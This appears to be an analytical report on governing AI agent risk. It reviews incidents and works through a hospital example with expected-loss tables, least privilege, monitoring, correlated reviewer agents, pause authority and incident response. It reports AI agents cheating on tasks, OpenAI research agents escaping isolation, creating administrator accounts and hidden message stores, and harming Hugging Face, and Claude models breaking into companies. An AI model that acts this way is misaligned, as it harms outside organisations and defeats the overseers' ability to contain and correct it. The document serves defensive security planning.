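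But an agent's risk depends on its model as well as on the person using it. In Gray Swan's tests, agents given the same tasks cheated in 0.8 to 62.8 percent of runs, depending on the model. People trained and chose those models, but people make and choose every machine, and that gives a company no reason to watch its employees instead of its agents.

The incidents that no person directed are also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about gradual adoption. OpenAI's experimental model did fail early, before anyone gave it important work, and OpenAI withdrew it. But the test, which was meant to reveal danger, harmed an outside company. People can also learn from early failures only if they notice them, and OpenAI and Anthropic discovered several of theirs only months later. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, called it a major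 warning shot and added that it might be the last.

### If misuse can't be prevented

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft from July, argues that it is not practical to stop sophisticated users from misusing AI, because they can turn to open-weight models however good the safeguards on hosted models become. Rescorla thinks well-funded attackers could use these models even without special knowledge of AI, and would be only slightly behind users of the best closed models.

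Many defences therefore belong at the point where an attacker would use what the AI produced. Rescorla recommends better ways to verify who is calling, to counter fraud with cloned voices, which cost one Swiss businessman several million francs. He would restrict the ingredients for chemical weapons. To defend against hacking, he would first repair software in hospitals, power and water systems, and widely used open-source programs.

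The evidence for Rescorla's claim is strong in hacking, as the government tests of Kimi K3 showed. But safeguards can be worth having even if they only cause delay. Mozilla reported that Claude Mythos found 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. He sets this example aside because Mozilla had early access to the model, but a developer can give defenders early access by holding a model back from everyone else.

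For an organisation's own agents, Rescorla recommends treating the model as "maximally malicious", so that the damage it can do depends mainly on its access. This assumption covers a dishonest supplier, a hijacking and an agent's own error, and a planner can use it to estimate a loss without knowing anyone's motive. For example, if a dental practice's bank limits the agent to £1,000 a day and the manager reviews the payments every five working days, the agent can lose at most £5,000 between reviews.

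Assuming that an agent is an enemy lets a planner estimate the worst loss it could cause, but not how likely that loss is. The planner needs to know the likelihood to decide whether the agent is worth using. Treating every agent as an enemy would also rule out most useful work, and Rescorla accepts that operators have to balance usefulness against danger.

### Where the views part

These writers could all agree on least privilege, but they differ over whether limits around a model are enough or the model itself must also behave better. The SANS diary focuses almost entirely on limits, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to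 CyberScoop.

The incidents support both positions. Anthropic believes working isolation would have prevented its four break-ins. OpenAI did isolate its agents, but they escaped through previously unknown flaws. Limits are the better starting point for most organisations because they can check a payment cap or a blocked connection themselves, but can't inspect a model's character. However, they can't close every dangerous route for an agent that needs the internet or a customer database, so the choice of model still matters.

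The value of safeguards inside a model also depends on the threat. Rescorla's argument is about people who can choose another model. An organisation's own agent normally runs on the model its operator picked, so training that model better directly reduces the risk. The drop from 80 to 30 percent in Anthropic's rebuilt test suggests this. A government deciding how to limit misuse should therefore expect less from such training than a company choosing an agent should.

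The dispute over people and agents is partly about where to spend money. Mimecast favours watching employees and the agents they install, and the harm recorded so far gives some support to putting people first. But that record is incomplete, because neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached about its models' break-ins had noticed anything. A company can avoid some of the choice by spending first on controls that apply to both people and agents. For example, a daily limit on exported patient records restrains the receptionist with a grudge, a thief using her password and the practice's own agent.

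## One security plan for both threats: a worked example

An organisation with a limited security budget has to decide how much to spend guarding against its own AI agents and how much on everything else. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar choice for the whole field of AI security by ranking the projects that experts thought most worth pursuing. Most of the team work at the testing company Irregular or at RAND.

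### How experts ranked the problem

One of these projects is to model how an AI system could attack the infrastructure that hosts it. It ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance, where it scored 29.13 and the tenth-place project scored 35.20.

The two rankings use different calculations. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of projects from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, then took the average. For cost-effectiveness they used this formula:

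cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted existing projects they could find in public sources. The formula assumes that a new project would share the benefit equally with those already under way. A moderately important project can therefore rank high if it is fairly easy and few people are working on it. Confidential computing, which protects data and models while a computer is using them, came fourth for importance but scored only 0.02 for cost-effectiveness, compared with 0.65 for modelling AI attacks.

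A single rating can change a project's importance score a lot, because a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. Participants could skip projects, and the published average and spread for this one are consistent with only eight ratings: two fives, three fours and three threes. If one of the fours had been a five, the average would have been about 40.4 and the project would have ranked sixth for importance. Its absence from the top ten is therefore weak evidence of low importance.

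Gekker and colleagues argue that an agent makes a dangerous attacker because it is already inside the network, often with wide permissions. Someone who influences it may not need to keep sending it commands, since it can choose its own next step. They also cite experiments by Irregular in which agents given harmless tasks exploited weaknesses or disabled defences when they met an obstacle. They recommend listing what agents can do that people can't, and what people can do that agents can't. For example, an agent can run thousands of probes at once but needs a person's help to plug in a USB stick.

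Their definition mostly covers agents that an attacker directs, although the attacker may be another AI system. They add that most of the work would also help against an agent that attacked without direction. Limits on access would, but studying attackers' aims would help less, because it wouldn't explain why an agent with an impossible task starts looking for a way out.

The researchers disclose several conflicts of interest. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI developers and governments, and two of those three co-founded the company and own part of it. A fourth, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, a startup that makes tools for monitoring agents. Irregular's staff also helped design the ranking method. The project that ranked second for cost-effectiveness, a set of standards for elite security testing, could expand Irregular's market. RAND told its independent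 reviewers about these conflicts and asked them to look for bias.

Irregular also built the exercises in which Claude models broke into real companies, so its staff have both direct experience of the problem and a commercial interest in it. The conflicts of interest are a reason for caution. A more basic reason not to copy the ranking into a security plan is that it shows where one more project would most help the field, while a hospital needs to know which protection to buy first.

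### A hospital group's expected losses

This example follows a hospital group whose AI agents do 10,000 tasks a day, including booking appointments, ordering supplies, paying invoices and updating patient records. The group and all its figures are invented to show the method. Real hospitals can start from sector guidance, such as the new guide to governing the cyber risks of AI described by the American Hospital Association (2026), which covers agents that act autonomously. Each hospital still has to make its own estimates.

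Suppose an agent seriously oversteps its instructions once in every million tasks. The group's agents complete a million tasks in 100 days, so the group should expect a serious overstep about every 100 days, or 3.65 a year. Tests could hardly confirm such a low rate because, by the rule of three, that would take three million runs without a serious overstep, or 300 days of the group's work.

Most oversteps do little damage, because a safeguard blocks them or staff reverse them in time. The group assumes that about one in 37 leads to a costly incident, which gives 0.1 such incidents a year. It makes similar estimates for the other three routes and multiplies each likelihood by the cost of one incident.

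| Source of harm | Incidents per year | Cost of one incident | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who break in, with or without AI | 0.3 | $10 million | $3.0 million |
| Hijacked agents | 0.2 | $4 million | $0.8 million |
| Authorised people who misuse AI | 0.05 | $8 million | $0.4 million |
| Agents acting unprompted | 0.1 | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| Total | | | $4.7 million |

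The two agent routes account for $1.3 million, or about 28 percent of the total. A plan that covered only break-ins and disloyal staff would miss that share.

The group would have better evidence for some rows than for others. It could use records of attacks on other hospitals to estimate the threat from outsiders, and test results and counts of hostile messages to estimate the threat from hijacked agents. The figure for agents acting unprompted would be the weakest, because it depends on a rare event that the group may never have seen. Some incidents fit two rows, such as when an outsider breaks in and then takes over an agent. The group should count each such incident once, under the route where it began.

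### Choosing between three controls

The group is considering three controls. Control A is least privilege for staff, programs and agents, and the group expects it to cut the loss from every route by 40 percent. Control B is a stronger login for staff, which would halve the loss from outsiders. Control C monitors agents' actions and blocks suspicious ones, which would cut the loss from both agent routes by 60 percent.

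| Control | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| A: least privilege | 0.4 × $4.7 million | $1.88 million |
| B: stronger staff login | 0.5 × $3.0 million | $1.5 million |
| C: monitoring agents' actions | 0.6 × ($0.8 million + $0.5 million) | $0.78 million |

Each saving is calculated as if the group adopted only that control. The savings can't be added up, because two controls may prevent the same loss. If the group adopted A first, the expected loss from outsiders would fall from $3.0 million to $1.8 million, and B would then save only $0.9 million. The table also leaves out what the controls cost. On these figures, control A would not be worth $2 million a year.

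Least privilege comes first because it works against every route. Monitoring comes last, but that depends on the weakest estimate in the plan. Let u be the number of costly incidents a year that agents cause unprompted. In millions of dollars, C saves 0.6 × (0.8 + 5u), while B still saves 1.5. The two are equal when:

0.6 × (0.8 + 5u) = 1.5

0.8 + 5u = 2.5

u = 0.34

Control C therefore ranks above B if agents, unprompted, cause more than 0.34 costly incidents a year (about one every three years). It ranks above A only if they cause more than 1.2 a year.

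| Costly unprompted incidents per year | A saves | B saves | C saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1.88 million | $1.5 million | $0.78 million |
| 0.34 | $2.36 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 1.2 | $4.08 million | $1.5 million | $4.08 million |

A change of model could easily cause a 3.4-fold increase, from 0.1 to 0.34. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated about 3.4 times as often as its successor, Opus 5.5. The group should therefore treat least privilege as the clear first choice and the order of the other two as unsettled.

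The organization can decide whether to fund monitoring or the stronger login first by recording serious oversteps and which of them prove costly. At the assumed rate, staff should find three or four serious oversteps a year. If they find 12 or 13, and the same proportion prove costly, funding monitoring first makes more sense.

### When one agent checks another

The group might also have one agent review another's work. This helps less if the two agents fail on the same tasks.

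Suppose an agent writes changes to patient records and gets a proportion p of them wrong. A second agent reviews each change and also fails on a proportion p. Score each agent 1 when it fails on a change and 0 when it doesn't. The average score is p and the variance, a measure of spread, is p(1 − p). The correlation between the two agents' failures, written ρ, is the amount by which joint failures exceed what chance would produce, divided by that variance:

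ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) ÷ (p(1 − p))

Rearranging gives:

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The p² term is the chance that both agents fail by coincidence, and the second term is the extra chance from weaknesses they share. If each agent fails on 2 percent of changes, p = 0.02 and the results are as follows:

| Author and reviewer | ρ | Chance that both fail | Bad changes that get through, per 1,000 |
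|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.4 |
| Models from different families | 0.26 | 0.0055 | 5.5 |
| Models from the same family | 0.36 | 0.0075 | 7.5 |
| Identical copies that always fail together | 1 | 0.02 | 20 |

Identical copies let through fifty times as many bad changes as independent agents, because the second copy fails whenever the first one does. Real copies do slightly better, since the same model can give different answers on different runs.

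The two middle values of ρ come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). The study had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, with the verdicts read from the models' internal activity. It found a correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. But pairing models from different families barely changed how often both accepted a false claim. With one method of reading the verdicts, the rate fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

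The hospital group might gain somewhat more from mixing model families. The models in the study made so many errors that coincidence explained about half of their joint failures. At a failure rate of 2 percent, shared weaknesses explain nearly all joint failures, so lowering the correlation ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 would prevent about a quarter of them. This estimate assumes that errors by agents editing patient records would be as correlated as errors by models judging simple claims, which the study did not test.

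A reviewer from another family can also make things worse if it is less accurate. When the two failure rates differ, the formula becomes:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If the outside reviewer fails on 5 percent of changes instead of 2 percent, the chance that both agents fail is about 0.0089, which is higher than the 0.0075 for the more accurate reviewer from the same family. The group should therefore give a reviewer's accuracy priority over whether it comes from a different family.

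An experiment on finding planted errors offers similar evidence. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documents. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a leading model from another developer found 56.7 percent. However, two reviews by the outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining models. A cheaper outside model was no better than the original.

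Using better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Adding more reviewers also has limited value. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which nine leading models acting as judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

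The group can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It could ask both agents whether an invoice is above the payment limit, then separately ask them whether it is at or below the limit. If both agents say yes to both questions, they share an error. This check misses agents that answer both questions wrongly, because their answers are consistent.

Official advice on such reviews differs. Gekker and colleagues warn against using them as a main safeguard, partly because the same planted text may fool both agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand recommend in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents check each other's outputs. They suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and several agents and a person approve those with high stakes.

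The two positions are compatible if the group uses a second agent to catch everyday mistakes but never relies on it as the only barrier to serious harm. For example, a second agent can check for wrong appointment times, but a clinician needs to check any change to a patient's recorded allergies.

### Planning for the worst consequence

The loss table is only as accurate as the likelihoods in it, and the group has little basis for estimating how likely agents are to act unprompted. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

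A planner can follow this advice without estimating how likely each threat is. For each permission, the planner works out the worst damage a person or an AI system could do with it, then tightens the permission until the organisation could withstand that damage.

| Permission | Worst consequence | Limit | What the group gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying suppliers | The agent empties a $20 million account | The bank caps payments at $50,000 a day, and staff check them daily | Large invoices wait for finance staff |
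| Editing patient records | Wrong allergies or doses spread across every hospital | The system keeps the old version, and clinicians approve changes to allergies and medicines | Clinicians' time |
| Deleting records and backups | The records are gone for good | The agent cannot delete anything | Staff do the deleting |
| Sending email | Thousands of patient files leak | The agent can write only to addresses on file, with a daily limit on attachments | Staff answer new contacts |

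The method also covers harm that the loss table handles badly. An average cost of $5 million doesn't show whether a patient might die, so the group should set a separate and much stricter limit on what agents may do to anyone's treatment.

Planning for the worst case can mean giving up a lot of useful work. The six agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In a hospital, that would rule out almost anything involving patient records. Suppose 2,000 of the group's 10,000 daily tasks involve such records, and using an agent saves six minutes of staff time on each. Without agents, staff would spend another 200 hours a day on these tasks. At $40 an hour, that is $8,000 a day, or about $2.9 million a year.

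The expected loss from both agent routes is $1.3 million a year, so a ban on these tasks would cost more than twice as much as it could save. This comparison relies on the likelihood estimates the group doesn't trust, but the expected loss would have to be more than twice the estimate before a ban saved more than it cost. A ban makes more sense for the few actions whose results the group could not undo or survive.

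Human approval also has a drawback. Gekker and colleagues expect that people who face constant requests will tire and approve them without reading. Staff would be more likely to read requests carefully if they had to approve only the tasks that could do lasting harm.

The group can therefore set limits on irreversible actions based on their worst consequences, and decide how to spend money on everything else based on expected losses. It can also give each agent narrow access at first and widen it as the agent builds up a record, as the six agencies recommend. But the group should never remove a limit on an irreversible action because an agent has a good record.

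### Who may stop an agent

Limits don't help much if everyone waits for someone else to act when an agent gets past them. Gekker and colleagues say that a good response plan clearly defines who has the authority to take disruptive steps, such as disabling an application. It also divides the work between the companies involved. The hospital group can disconnect an agent from its systems, but only the model's developer can retrain the model or return customers to an earlier version.

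The group needs someone with this authority on duty at all hours, and the authority should widen with seniority.

| Who | What they may do without asking |
|---|---|
| Anyone who works with an agent | Pause that agent |
| The security lead on duty | Stop all agents from paying, sending or changing anything, while letting them read |
| The incident manager, with a senior doctor | Shut down every agent, and decide when to restart |

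The group should not need proof of an incident before pausing an agent. Suppose pausing its agents for an hour costs $5,000 in delays, and a serious incident caused by an agent acting unprompted costs $5 million. If the pause would prevent that loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real incident is above 0.1 percent. But a hundred unnecessary pauses a year would cost $500,000, as much as the expected loss from agents acting unprompted.

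Restarting should be harder than pausing. The person who approves it should not be the manager whose team depends on the agent.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend automatic rules that cut an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly. They say that people must decide in advance which actions need approval, and that the agent should have no say in that decision or in its own privileges.

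Stopping an agent in a hospital can itself cause harm. For example, switching off an agent that passes urgent test results to doctors may delay treatment. The group needs a manual procedure for each such task, and staff who have practised it recently.

### Responding before the source is known

Existing incident guidance gives limited help when the source of an attack is unclear. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) describes how NIST might revise its main guide to incident response. Nelson lists AI as a victim, as a deceiver, and as a multiplier of an attacker's or defender's strength. An agent that does harm unprompted fits none of these roles well, so the group should cover that case in its own plan. Nelson also notes that the current guide doesn't assume that defenders use AI.

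OpenAI had to respond in this way on 19 July 2026, before anyone had connected the activity in its research systems to Hugging Face. Staff stopped the hacking tests and began rebuilding the affected systems. Early on 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages.

Staff also copied the files that the agents had stored with an outside company, then removed the originals. These files included the credentials that linked the agents to Hugging Face. If staff had deleted everything without copying it, they might have stopped the agents without learning whom the agents had harmed.

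Hugging Face also took several steps that did not depend on who the attacker was. It replaced other keys as well as the ones it knew the intruder had taken, and checked that nobody had tampered with the software it publishes. It then advised its users to replace their access tokens and look for unusual activity in their accounts.

The hospital group could follow a similar order:

1. Suspend every account involved, whether a person or an agent uses it, and cancel its keys.
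2. Copy the logs and affected files to storage that no agent can change.
3. Switch urgent work to the manual procedures.
4. Search for accounts, keys and files that the intruder may have left behind.
5. Send the times and network addresses to the suppliers of the group's agents and to the major AI developers, and ask them to check their own records.
6. Start preparing any legally required reports, since the deadlines may pass before anyone knows the cause.

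The first two steps should happen at almost the same time, because cancelling keys can warn an intruder, who may then try to destroy evidence. The agent that normally summarises the group's logs may also be involved, so the group should use a different model or a person for the investigation.

Once investigators can trace the harmful action to an instruction, the response depends on who gave it.

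| What the records show | What to do next |
|---|---|
| An outsider used stolen access | Close the way in, and work with the police |
| An outsider's text steered the agent | Block the text, and check every other agent that may have read it |
| An authorised person told the agent to do it | Suspend that person's access, and review what else they asked for |
| No person asked for it | Pause other agents that run on the same model, and rerun the task in a sandbox |

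The last case calls for the widest pause because other copies of the model may have the same fault. It is also the hardest to confirm, since investigators have to rule out an instruction they haven't found.

After its incident, OpenAI brought models back into use one type of work at a time and did not automatically approve even lower-risk hacking tests. If the hospital group still doesn't know the source after several days, it can do the same. It can restart tasks whose worst outcome it could bear, such as booking appointments, and leave payments and patient records to its staff until it knows more.
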